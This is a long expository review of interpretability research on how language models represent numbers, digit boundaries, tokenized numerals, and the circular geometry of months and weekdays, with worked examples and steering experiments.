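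The study put the numbers 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged the hidden states over four sentences and measured the distance between every pair of numbers. It then compared two predictions. One was the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers. The other added a fixed amount if one number had a single digit and the other had two:

$$d(x,y) = |\log x - \log y| + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if a boundary lies between } x \text{ and } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

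The second prediction ranked the distances more accurately at every layer of every model in the main analysis. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between neighbouring numbers. Around 15, where the number of digits stays the same, the step was about average. Adding a made-up boundary there made the prediction worse in all six models.

Including a boundary at 100 also raised the rank correlation, by 0.16 to 0.48 for the numbers 70 to 130, while a made-up boundary at 150 raised it by only 0.01 to 0.04. The study describes the effect at 100 as roughly 4 to 13 times larger than at 10, but these gains aren't comparable. The logarithms of 70 and 130 differ by only 0.62, so adding 1 to the predicted distance across the boundary ranks every pair that crosses it as farther apart than every pair that doesn't. Between 4 and 20, the logarithms differ by up to 1.61,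 so the added 1 changes the ranking less.

Two further controls tested whether any category boundary would improve the prediction. With temperatures from −20 to 100 °C, a boundary between cold and hot at about 22 °C didn't improve it in any of the models. This is a weak comparison, since people don't agree on where hot begins. The study also replaced the numbers with made-up words such as "glorp" and told the models their order. Adding a boundary then raised the correlation by less than 0.02.

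### Why the number of tokens is not enough

The Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi models use one more token for 10 than for 9. The additional token could explain the extra distance between the two numbers, but Llama 3 uses a single token for each and still has the gap. Its step from 9 to 10 was about 1.6 times the average step in the instruction-trained version and 1.7 times in the base version, which was trained only to predict text.

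Llama 3 also uses a single token for each number on either side of 100, although *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* states at one point that all the tokenizers add a token there. The two Llama models had gains of 0.32 and 0.31 at 100, larger than those for Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, which do add a token. The effect therefore does not require an extra token.

The study concludes that a change in the number of characters is enough. But Llama 3 receives 9 and 10 as single tokens (entries 24 and 605 in its vocabulary), not as characters, so it must learn this difference in length from how the tokens occur in text.

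Writing conventions could create such a difference. Many English style guides tell writers to spell out numbers below ten, so the numeral 9 is more typical of scores, tables and lists, while 10 is also common in ordinary sentences. The tokenizer could also contribute, because it splits longer numbers. For example, it splits 2009 into 200 and 9, so the token for 9 often stands for the end of a year. Retraining a model on text that uses numerals throughout would test the first explanation, and changing only the token boundaries would test the second.

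A model can have the gap without being able to identify one-digit numbers. When the models were asked to classify numbers this way, only Gemma and Qwen switched their answers at or near 10.

Some evidence suggests that the gap also affects behaviour. The study tested this in the instruction-following Llama 3 8B by adding the direction that separates numbers below 10 from the others to the hidden states while the model compared two numbers. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence score by 0.62, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, the change was only 0.02. However, among the numbers 4 to 20, those below 10 are also the smallest, so the intervention may have changed the represented size rather than the number of digits. Repeating it with a direction that separates numbers below 15 from the rest would help distinguish these two explanations.

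### A logarithmic scale with steps

The representations also follow a smoother scale underlying these steps. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured distances between the hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people notice is proportional to the size of what they are comparing, so 5 and 6 are easier to tell apart than 95 and 96. A logarithmic scale also places 5 and 6 further apart than 95 and 96, because it spaces equal ratios equally.

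The logarithmic scale fitted the measured distances better than an ordinary number line at every layer in the main analysis. At Llama's best layers, its rank correlation with those distances was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the number line. When Cacioli separated the contributions, the logarithm of the number accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance in distance and the digit count for 8% to 15%.

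The two are closely related, because the digit count is a logarithm rounded down:

$$\text{digits}(n) = \lfloor \log_{10} n \rfloor + 1 .$$

The number of digits in a whole number stays at 1 up to 9, then rises to 2 at 10 and 3 at 100, while the number's logarithm rises smoothly. A representation can follow the smooth curve and still have a small jump at each of these points. Only the jumps reflect the notation, because doubling a number moves it the same distance along a logarithmic scale whatever base it is written in, but in base eight the jumps would come between 7 and 8 and between 63 and 64.

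Cacioli suggests that the logarithmic scale comes from how often numbers occur. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a whole number $n$ was roughly proportional to $n^{-0.77}$, so small numbers were much more common than large ones. According to the theory of efficient coding, a system with limited precision should represent the common, small numbers more precisely. Small numbers would presumably be common in any notation, but Cacioli didn't vary the frequencies to test whether the scale would change too.

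Cacioli's results are compatible with the digit circles that Levy and Geva found. Apart from the numbers 1 to 9, every number in Cacioli's set ends in 0 or 5, so the experiment could hardly have detected a circle for the last digit. Cacioli also planned to look for repeating patterns only if the smooth scales fitted poorly. They didn't, so Cacioli never ran that test.

Written form had a stronger effect on measurements. Equal durations in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less similar to each other than different durations in the same unit. As with the digit count, the scale was clearest in different layers from those where it most affected comparisons. At layer 5 of Llama, moving the hidden state along the direction for size affected comparisons about four times as much as moving it along a random direction, but at layer 23 only 1.2 times as much.

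### How tokenizers cut numbers

Models differ in how much of a number's written form they receive. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes two common approaches. The Qwen models, Google's PaLM and the early Llama models give every digit its own token. OpenAI's open-weight GPT models and Llama 3 use tokens of up to three digits.

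A tokenizer that makes chunks can start from the left or from the right. These are the three versions of 1234 + 5678 = 6912:

| Tokenizer | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 9, 1, 2 |
| Chunks from the left | 123, 4 | 567, 8 | 691, 2 |
| Chunks from the right | 1, 234 | 5, 678 | 6, 912 |

With single digits, calculating 1234 + 5678 is the column addition taught in school. 4 + 8 is 12, so the last digit is 2 and 1 carries over. Then 3 + 7 + 1 is 11, 2 + 6 + 1 is 9 and 1 + 5 is 6. With three-digit chunks from the right, 234 + 678 is 912 with no carry, and the first chunk is 1 + 5 = 6. This takes fewer steps, but the model has to learn sums for a million possible pairs of chunks instead of a hundred pairs of digits.

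With chunks from the left, 4 + 8 again leaves 2 and carries 1, and 123 + 567 + 1 is 691. The chunks line up only because both numbers and the answer have four digits. In 1234 + 567, the first number is split into 123 and 4 but the second is the single token 567, so the model has to add the 7 inside 567 to the 4, and the 56 to 123. The answer can also have more digits than the numbers being added. The sum 5678 + 5678 is 11356, which is split into 113 and 56, so the model must work out that the answer has five digits before it can produce the first token. Chunks from the right would be 11 and 356, which keeps the last three digits together.

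Cutting numerals from the left is standard in GPT-style tokenizers. Dutulescu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Singh and Strouse found that this reduces accuracy in arithmetic, and that cutting from the right or using single digits improves it. The numeral and its base are the same in each case, so the difference in accuracy comes from the input format.

### Why splitting numbers encourages decimal structure

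How a tokenizer splits numbers can also determine whether arithmetic training produces decimal structure. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers with about 300 million parameters from scratch on two versions of an addition task. In one, the numbers had up to nine digits and took up to three tokens each. In the other, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token.

With the longer numbers, the networks developed clear decimal spikes, and linear probes could read the last digit almost perfectly with every optimizer. With single tokens, the probes stayed near chance, and any spikes depended on the optimizer and the random starting point. Only one of the two networks trained with AdamW eventually learned to add numbers it hadn't seen.

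Fu and colleagues explain this through the remainders that the longer sums require. If $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ are matching three-digit chunks of the two numbers and their sum, then

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the 0 or 1 carried over from the chunk to the right, and "mod 1000" means the remainder on division by 1,000. In 482,915 + 300,200, the last chunks add up to 1,115. The model has to output 115 and carry 1, which gives 482 + 300 + 1 = 783 for the first chunk. The numbers wrap around at 1,000, so 915 + 200 has the same last chunk as 100 + 15. Because 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10, remainders for these smaller numbers help to narrow down the answer.

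The single-token sums never wrap around. A network can compute 300 + 400 = 700 by moving along an ordinary number line, or it can memorise the answer, since there are only 500,500 such sums and training repeated them about a thousand times. Nothing in the task favours remainders modulo 1,000 over remainders modulo 1,111.

The equation assumes that the tokenizer splits digits into chunks from the right. If it splits from the left, the last chunk of the answer may have one, two or three digits, and it equals the remainder when the answer is divided by 10, 100 or 1,000. Each of these remainders depends on the last digits of the numbers being added, so representing those digits is useful for computing the answer in either case.

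The two tasks also differed in the length of the numbers, so Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit addition with two tokenizers, one that split numbers into three-digit chunks and one that kept most numbers whole. Again, only the networks trained on chunks developed decimal structure. But a vocabulary that keeps six-digit numbers whole needs close to a million number tokens, and each appears in training much less often than one of a thousand chunks. The networks trained on whole numbers may have failed to develop decimal structure because they had too few examples of each token, not just because the sums didn't wrap around.

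The researchers also tested whether existing models combine information from several tokens. They probed the hidden state at the last token of numbers up to 999,999. Llama 3 8B reached a kappa of 92.1 for the remainder on division by 1,000. But nine in ten numbers in this range have six digits, and the last token of a six-digit number is already the answer, such as 915 in 482915. The remainder on division by 7 is a better test because it depends on every token, and the model performed at chance on it.

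### Why a model might put 9.11 above 9.9

The same characters can also belong to more than one convention. As a decimal, 9.11 is smaller than 9.9, but it comes later as a date, software version, section number or Bible verse. Dutulescu and colleagues, citing work from 2024, use the mistaken claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 as an example of the numerical errors language models make. Also in 2024, the research organisation Transluce linked the error to neurons (individual units in a model's MLP layers) for dates and Bible verses.

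This explanation fits the effect of int() and str() on the similarity ratings, where the context also changed how the models treated the same digits. The tokenizer may also contribute. A tokenizer that groups digits into chunks turns the part after the decimal point into 11 in one number and 9 in the other, and 11 is the larger whole number. With single-digit tokens, the first comparison after the point is between 1 and 9, which gives the right answer.

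The two explanations make different predictions for 9.87 and 9.9. If interference from dates and Bible verses causes the error, it should mostly disappear, because no month has an 87th day and hardly any chapter of the Bible has 87 verses. If the model is comparing 87 with 9 as whole numbers, the error should remain. The evidence concerns models from 2024, and the error may be rare or absent in current ones.

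### Encodings that avoid the split

Dutulescu and colleagues tried to give models a number's value more directly by putting an extra token before each number and computing the token's vector from the number itself. When the model writes a number, the value isn't available yet, so the model predicts this vector first and uses it to produce the digits.

Small models with the GPT-2 architecture were trained from scratch on arithmetic, comparisons and conversions with numbers of up to seven digits. The standard version, which received single digits, got 68.7% of the answers exactly right, and the best version with the extra vector got 72.4%. Accuracy on multiplication rose from 24.5% to 36.7%, but accuracy on finding remainders fell from 7.6% to 5.1%.

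An older method that writes the number of digits before each number did worse overall, at 63.3%, but reached 54.5% on multiplication. For that task, writing out the length of the answer seems to have helped more than the vector did.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues make a larger change in *FoNE*, replacing all the tokens of a number with one vector that has two coordinates for each digit. Two coordinates are enough to place a digit on a circle, as in the representations that Levy and Geva found. On addition with six-digit decimals, this method needed 64 times less data to reach 99% accuracy than either single digits or ordinary tokens. A model with 38 million parameters got every answer right on more than 100,000 test problems in addition, subtraction and multiplication, and did better than a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 that the researchers had fine-tuned on the task.

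These results suggest that splitting numbers into tokens makes arithmetic harder to learn. But both methods still use base ten. FoNE gives each decimal digit its own coordinates, and Dutulescu and colleagues compute their extra vector with a network that takes the number's decimal digits as input. They considered giving the network the plain value instead, but found this unstable for large numbers and too insensitive to small differences between fractions.

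Decimal digits may help partly because the answers are in decimal too. One could test this by giving FoNE coordinates for base-eight digits while still asking for answers in base ten. If FoNE then needed much more data, a good part of its advantage would come from using the same base as the text.

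## The circles of months and weekdays

Months and weekdays have an order, as numbers do, but theirs runs in a loop, with January following December and Monday following Sunday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that weekdays and months each lie in calendar order around a circle in the hidden states of three small open models: GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

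The researchers searched GPT-2 and Mistral for structure without starting from the calendar. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, kept only the part of each hidden state that a single group accounts for, and plotted that part along its principal components. They looked through about 500 groups for GPT-2 and 2,000 for Mistral, and the clearest shapes were those of the days, the months and, in GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century. For Llama, they directly plotted hidden states from calendar questions.

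Anyone who inspects thousands of plots will find some patterns by chance. Seven weekdays can go around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so finding them in calendar order by chance is conceivable. Twelve months can go around in about 20 million orders, so chance is a poor explanation for finding them in calendar order.

### Changing the day during a run

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use the circles. Their prompts were simple calendar questions, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama got 29 of the 49 weekday questions right and 143 of the 144 month questions, and Mistral got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to answer such questions.

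In Mistral and Llama, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the hidden state at the day's token to a point on a circle, with the seven days evenly spaced. They then changed the hidden state so that the probe's output moved, for example, from Monday to Thursday, and replaced everything else in the hidden state with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole hidden state from a Thursday prompt. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

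Two coordinates are thus enough for the model to identify the day in the question, but this doesn't yet show that the circular order matters, because the probe used five principal components. A linear map from five dimensions can place seven days fairly close to any arrangement, including a scrambled one.

A second test is better on this point, because it used the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral without any calendar labels. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Changing the day within that plane put the new answer's logit ahead of the old one's by 2.01 on average, which is odds of roughly 7 to 1. The purpose-built probe gave a lead of 2.58, or roughly 13 to 1. The plane also worked in neighbouring layers. At layer 6 it gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe from layer 8 gave none.

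The researchers also moved the hidden state to points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's top answer depended mainly on the angle, so the direction from the centre identifies the day. This doesn't explain how the models get from the day to the answer.

### Why co-occurrence produces a circle

Karkada and colleagues trace the circles to co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other compared with chance. They measure it as

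$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} .$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting more, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ reflect how common each word is on its own. The value is 0 if the words occur independently and positive if they appear together more often than that. Methods such as word2vec choose embeddings whose dot products match this table as closely as possible. (The dot product of two vectors is what you get by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the results.)

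In the month table for Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them, a property called translation symmetry. January and March, for example, have about the same value as June and August. Because the year wraps around, the table is a circulant matrix, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place.

Four seasons make a small enough case to work through. Suppose that each season has a value of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

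$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The main components of the embeddings come from the eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, here one per season, that the matrix multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. Take the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0. The first row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the second gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The other two rows give −0.8 and 0, so the result is 0.8 times the original pattern. The full set is:

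| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

To get one coordinate of the embeddings from each pattern, we scale the pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first pattern is the same for every season, so principal component analysis removes it by subtracting the average. The next two are a cosine and a sine, sampled four times a year. They put winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63), a quarter turn apart on a circle.

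The points lie on a circle because the two eigenvalues are equal. If they were unequal, the loop would be longer in one direction than in the other. Translation symmetry forces the eigenvalues to be equal. If we move every season along by one place, the table stays the same but the cosine pattern turns into the sine pattern, so the matrix must stretch both patterns by the same amount.

The circle dominates when co-occurrence falls off with distance, as it does for the months. Symmetry alone is not enough. If opposite seasons appeared together more often than neighbouring ones, with a row of 1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, the eigenvalues would be 1.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1, and the strongest pattern after the constant one would be the alternating one, which groups winter with summer.

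Twelve months give a longer series of waves. After the constant pattern comes a cosine and sine pair that completes one cycle a year, then a pair that completes two, and so on. Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of months falls off roughly exponentially. For that case, and for many evenly spaced points, they derive the size of the $n$th pair as

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2n^2}} ,$$

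where $\sigma$ is larger the more slowly co-occurrence falls. Whatever the value of $\sigma$, the second pair is more than half as large as the first. The months therefore shouldn't form a flat circle. They should also rise and fall twice on the way round, like the rim of a saddle.

Published plots of the circles often show only two dimensions, which hides any variation in a third. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, replotted Mistral's days and months in three dimensions and found that both loops weave through the third.

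The derivation applies to word embeddings, which are learned only from co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues also compared its predictions with hidden states in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found that the months had the predicted shape. The ambiguous word "May" moved towards its place on the circle over the model's layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is", but not when the prompt was only the month's name.

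### Why years form an open curve

Years can have the same symmetry without forming a circle. How often two years appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are, but the sequence does not loop from 2020 back to 1700. Suppose we cut the ring of seasons between autumn and winter, so that they sit at opposite ends of a line, and lower their value from 0.5 to 0.1. The eigenvalues become about 2.0, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and no two of them are equal any more.

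The pattern with eigenvalue 1.1 now changes steadily from one end of the line to the other. The next one puts both ends on one side and the middle on the other, which bends the line into an arch. The last one goes up and down along the line. With hundreds of years instead of four seasons, there are many of these faster waves, which appear as ripples along the arch.

In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the years from 1700 to 2020 follow such a curve, with kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the war years that how often they co-occur with other years no longer depends only on the interval between them. Engels and colleagues had described GPT-2's representation of the twentieth-century years as circular. Modell and colleagues measured the order of these years along the curve and found a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order.

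Notation also affects how Gemma represents years. Its tokenizer splits years into single digits, and years that share their last one or two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar hidden states. The long curve reflects the passage of time, while the extra similarity between years a century apart comes from writing them in base ten and splitting them into digits.

### Deleting the co-occurrences between months

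The circle of months does not come only from the way people mention months together. Karkada and colleagues took a table of co-occurrences for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia and set every entry for a pair of months to 0, the value for independent words. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 coordinates from the altered table. The months (again without May) still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their embeddings were close to the deleted entries.

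The information comes from seasonal words in the rest of the vocabulary. December and January share words such as "ski", so they end up close together even if the table no longer links them directly. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word $i$ a time of year $t_i$ at which it is most common. Its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr),$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If two words depend on each other only through the season, then averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on $t_i - t_j$. Translation symmetry thus holds for all the seasonal words together, and the months are just twelve of them.

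The deleted entries are only 144 of the table's 625 million. Embeddings with 1,000 coordinates can store only the strongest patterns in the table, and setting 144 entries to zero hardly affects those patterns. In the simplified theory, embeddings with as many coordinates as there are words would reproduce the table exactly, including the zeros. The circle therefore comes back only because the embeddings compress the table.

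The twelve months and just ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, even with the entries between months still at 0. The number words "one" to "seventeen", which are equally common all year, did not restore it.

This experiment changed a table of statistics, and no one has retrained a language model to match. It also left in place the indirect effects of the deleted pairs. For example, a sentence about snow in December and January still links "snow" to both months. Removing all such sentences from the text would be a stricter test.

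### Correlated words in a compressed space

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar explanation with a different kind of network. They reduced each passage of Wikipedia text to a list of which of 10,000 common words it contains, ignoring word order. They then trained a small network to compress each list into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct the list from them. The months formed a circle both in the lists and in the network's learned weights.

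Prieto and colleagues show that interference between words sharing the same coordinates can help a network when those words tend to occur together. The usual view of such compression is that a network should limit interference by keeping the words as far apart as it can. In their network, "Christmas" lies near "December", so when December is in a passage, it adds to the evidence for Christmas. If all twelve months are present, as in a list of dates, their contributions nearly cancel and the network doesn't wrongly infer Christmas.

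This arrangement depends on the compression. With more coordinates, the network began to store the months at right angles to each other, and the circle faded. Roman numerals kept their order at sizes where the months had already lost theirs, so the size at which a pattern disappears also depends on the words.

Prieto and colleagues also point out that networks that learn addition with wrap-around form circles even when the training data contain no correlations between the numbers. One such network had 94% accuracy when only the directions of the circles were kept, and 3% when those directions were removed. A circle in a plot could therefore come from word statistics or from a computation that needs it. Word statistics are the more likely source in GPT-2, which has the circles but can't answer the calendar questions.

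### Climate, calendar and the seven-day week

These experiments can't separate the effects of the calendar on the circle of months from those of the climate. "Ski" and "beach" are tied to the weather and "Christmas" to a date, but in most English text the same weather comes at the same dates each year. Australian text would separate the two effects to some extent, because Christmas there falls in beach weather. A model trained on that text should still arrange the months in a circle in the same order, but "beach" should move to the other side of it.

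The removal test shows that the order of the months doesn't depend on people reciting them together. This supports the expectation that the names in a thirteen-month calendar would also form a loop.

The week follows no season or other natural cycle, so if a model places Sunday next to Monday, that must come from what people do and write. The circle of weekdays is therefore a clearer case of a convention shaping a model's geometry than the circle of months, which partly reflects the seasons. If people kept a ten-day week, the circle of weekdays would have ten points.

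The convention could produce the weekday circle in two ways. People name neighbouring days together, as in "open Monday and Tuesday", and they arrange their lives by the week, so words such as "church", "office" and "nightclub" appear more often with some days than others. Karkada and colleagues mention weekdays but did not run the removal test on them, which would mean deleting the co-occurrences between days. If the circle remained, its source would be weekly habits, and if it vanished, its source would be the naming of days together, which is closer to notation in the narrow sense.

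Weekly habits should also make the circle less regular, because the weekend differs from the other days. There is some sign of this in Mistral. In the plots by Engels and colleagues, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, much as "winter" lies between December and January. Co-occurrence would explain both positions, since a word that appears about equally often with two neighbours should end up between them.

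### Steering smoothly from day to day

A day is also a stretch of time, and late Monday evening is closer to Tuesday than Monday morning is. A model might therefore represent the week as a continuous ring on which the day names mark positions, or it might represent seven separate days arranged in a circle. The theory of Modell and colleagues allows for both, since it predicts an unbroken curve for a concept with continuous values and seven points for a concept with seven values.

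Engels and colleagues noted that their plots show no points between neighbouring days. To test whether points could fall there, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 of 32, the early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously, but they did not intervene to test whether the model uses these shifts.

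Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, intervened along the circle in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the hidden states at layer 28 for each correct answer. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and did the same for the months.

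They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities, which formed a loop too. When the answer is Friday, Llama gives most of the probability to Friday and most of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. Distances along this curve correlated with distances along the hidden-state curve at 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the hidden states matched the outputs less well, at 0.89 and 0.53.

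The researchers then steered the hidden state from one day to another in 50 small steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, which cuts across the circle, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Steering along the curve also kept the outputs closer to the model's normal ones. Their average distance from normal outputs was 0.34 for days and 0.36 for months, compared with 0.93 and 1.09 for the straight line.

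This is good evidence that the order of the days affects the output, but weaker evidence about whether the ring is continuous. Layer 28 is close to the end of the model, and probabilities can always change gradually. Moving from a state that produces "Tuesday" to one that produces "Wednesday" may pass through a mixture of the two answers, even if no state in between represents a time between the two days.

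### Evidence for seven separate days

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the continuous reading directly in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted the same kind of curve but steered at the day token in layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train."

In Llama, moving around the ring at a constant speed changed the output little near each day and a lot between days, so the output changed in steps. The output changed more smoothly when the researchers steered at layer 28 instead. They found the same contrast with the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used, where the two experiments also differ in what they steer. At layer 2 they changed the day named in the question, and at layer 28 they changed the answer the model is about to give.

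They also measured how strongly the hidden state at layer 28 responds to a tiny change at layer 2. The response had seven minima, one at each day, which extended towards the centre of the ring and beyond its edge like the spokes of a wheel. This fits the earlier finding that Mistral's answers depend mainly on the angle.

The strength of the pattern varies a lot. For small changes along the ring, the response at points between days was 3.7 times as strong as at the days themselves in Llama and 6.7 times in Mistral, but only 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For changes in all directions combined, the ratios were 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The interpretation also relies on earlier findings that naturally occurring hidden states tend to lie where small changes have little effect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands why this happens or how reliable a sign it is.

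Their test with times of day doesn't rely on that assumption. They gave Llama sentences, each naming one of 22 clock hours and then a day, and compared the hidden states at the day's token. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart on the ring. If the hours filled the gaps between days, those just before and after midnight should be about 25 degrees from the middle of their day, but the largest shift was 6.3 degrees.

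The small shifts went in the expected direction, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. But phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size, which considerably weakens the evidence from "very early" and "very late".

Llama represents the hour almost entirely outside the plane of the weekdays. An experiment tested which part the model uses by steering the hidden state at the day's token in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to the next or previous day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the ring that separates late from early changed the prediction by one to two hours.

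The gaps could instead represent uncertainty about the day. The researchers tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the hidden states moved towards the centre along one day's spoke and did not cross the gap to the other. This was clear for days two or three apart, but the spokes of neighbouring days are too close together to separate the two groups cleanly.

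Finally, Gupta and colleagues checked ordinary text. They took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to locate the plane of the weekdays and analysed the other 32,799. At first, the hidden states for the same day were widely scattered, typically lying 0.65 times the ring's radius from their average.

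Most of the scatter came from context that shifts all seven days together. When the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius and the hidden states formed seven separate clusters.

This is weaker evidence against a continuous ring than it may seem. English usually puts the time of day after the name of the day, as in "Monday evening". The model processes text from left to right, so its representation at the "Monday" token can't depend on the "evening" that follows. The clock-time experiment avoids this problem by putting the time first.

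Together, the results favour seven separate days over a continuous ring, most clearly in Llama, where the researchers ran the tests with clock times, uncertainty and web text. They are compatible with the smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues found, if that smoothness comes from the output probabilities. If the model represents seven separate days, the conventional division into days is part of the representation itself, whereas the names on a continuous ring would only label a scale that could exist without them.

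The months, which Gupta and colleagues did not test, may be different because people divide them into named dates. Modell and colleagues found that all 365 dates form a loop in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, and Karkada and colleagues found the same in word embeddings that treated each date as a single word. Many named dates therefore lie between the middle of June and the middle of July. Steering a model from June to July at an early layer would show whether it passes through those dates or jumps from one month to the next.

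## Calendar questions answered with base-ten addition

A model that arranges the months in a circle could naturally find the month six months after August by going halfway round. If each month takes up 30 degrees, August is at 240 degrees, and adding 180 degrees for six months gives 420. This is the same position as 60 degrees, which is February. The method needs no extra step for passing the end of the year.

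Engels and colleagues found that moving the month around the circle changed the answer. That result fits this method, but it would also fit any other method that begins by identifying the month.

### Addition as rotation in a small network

The idea of rotation comes from networks that learn only modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are 12,769 such problems, and the network trained on 30% of them. At first it only memorised these, but after about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get nearly all the others right.

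The researchers worked out the method from the trained weights. The network represents each number $a$ by the cosine and sine of an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so the numbers from 0 to 112 go round a circle $k$ times. To add $a$ and $b$, it adds their angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, using the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
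$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta.$$

Each possible answer $c$ gets a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder.

A single circle would leave little room for error, because the highest-scoring wrong answer would get 0.998 and the right one would get 1. The network uses five circles, with frequencies $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores worse on others. Removing these five frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

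These circles don't depend on base ten, because the network received each number as a single token and the only period in the task was 113. If a language model treated the calendar the same way, it would add months on a circle with a period of 12 and weekdays on one with a period of 7.

### Ordinary sums on decimal circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models also compute ordinary sums by rotation, even though these sums don't wrap around. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters.

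"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes the hidden state for each number as a helix, which combines a straight line that gives the number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the Fourier spectrum, but the paper includes 100 partly because people count in base ten.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted helix for the correct number. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching in the whole hidden state and 3.09 for a fitted polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work.

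On these circles, 6 + 8 looks like this:

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of the angles | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | An even number |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | Remainder 4 on division by 5 |
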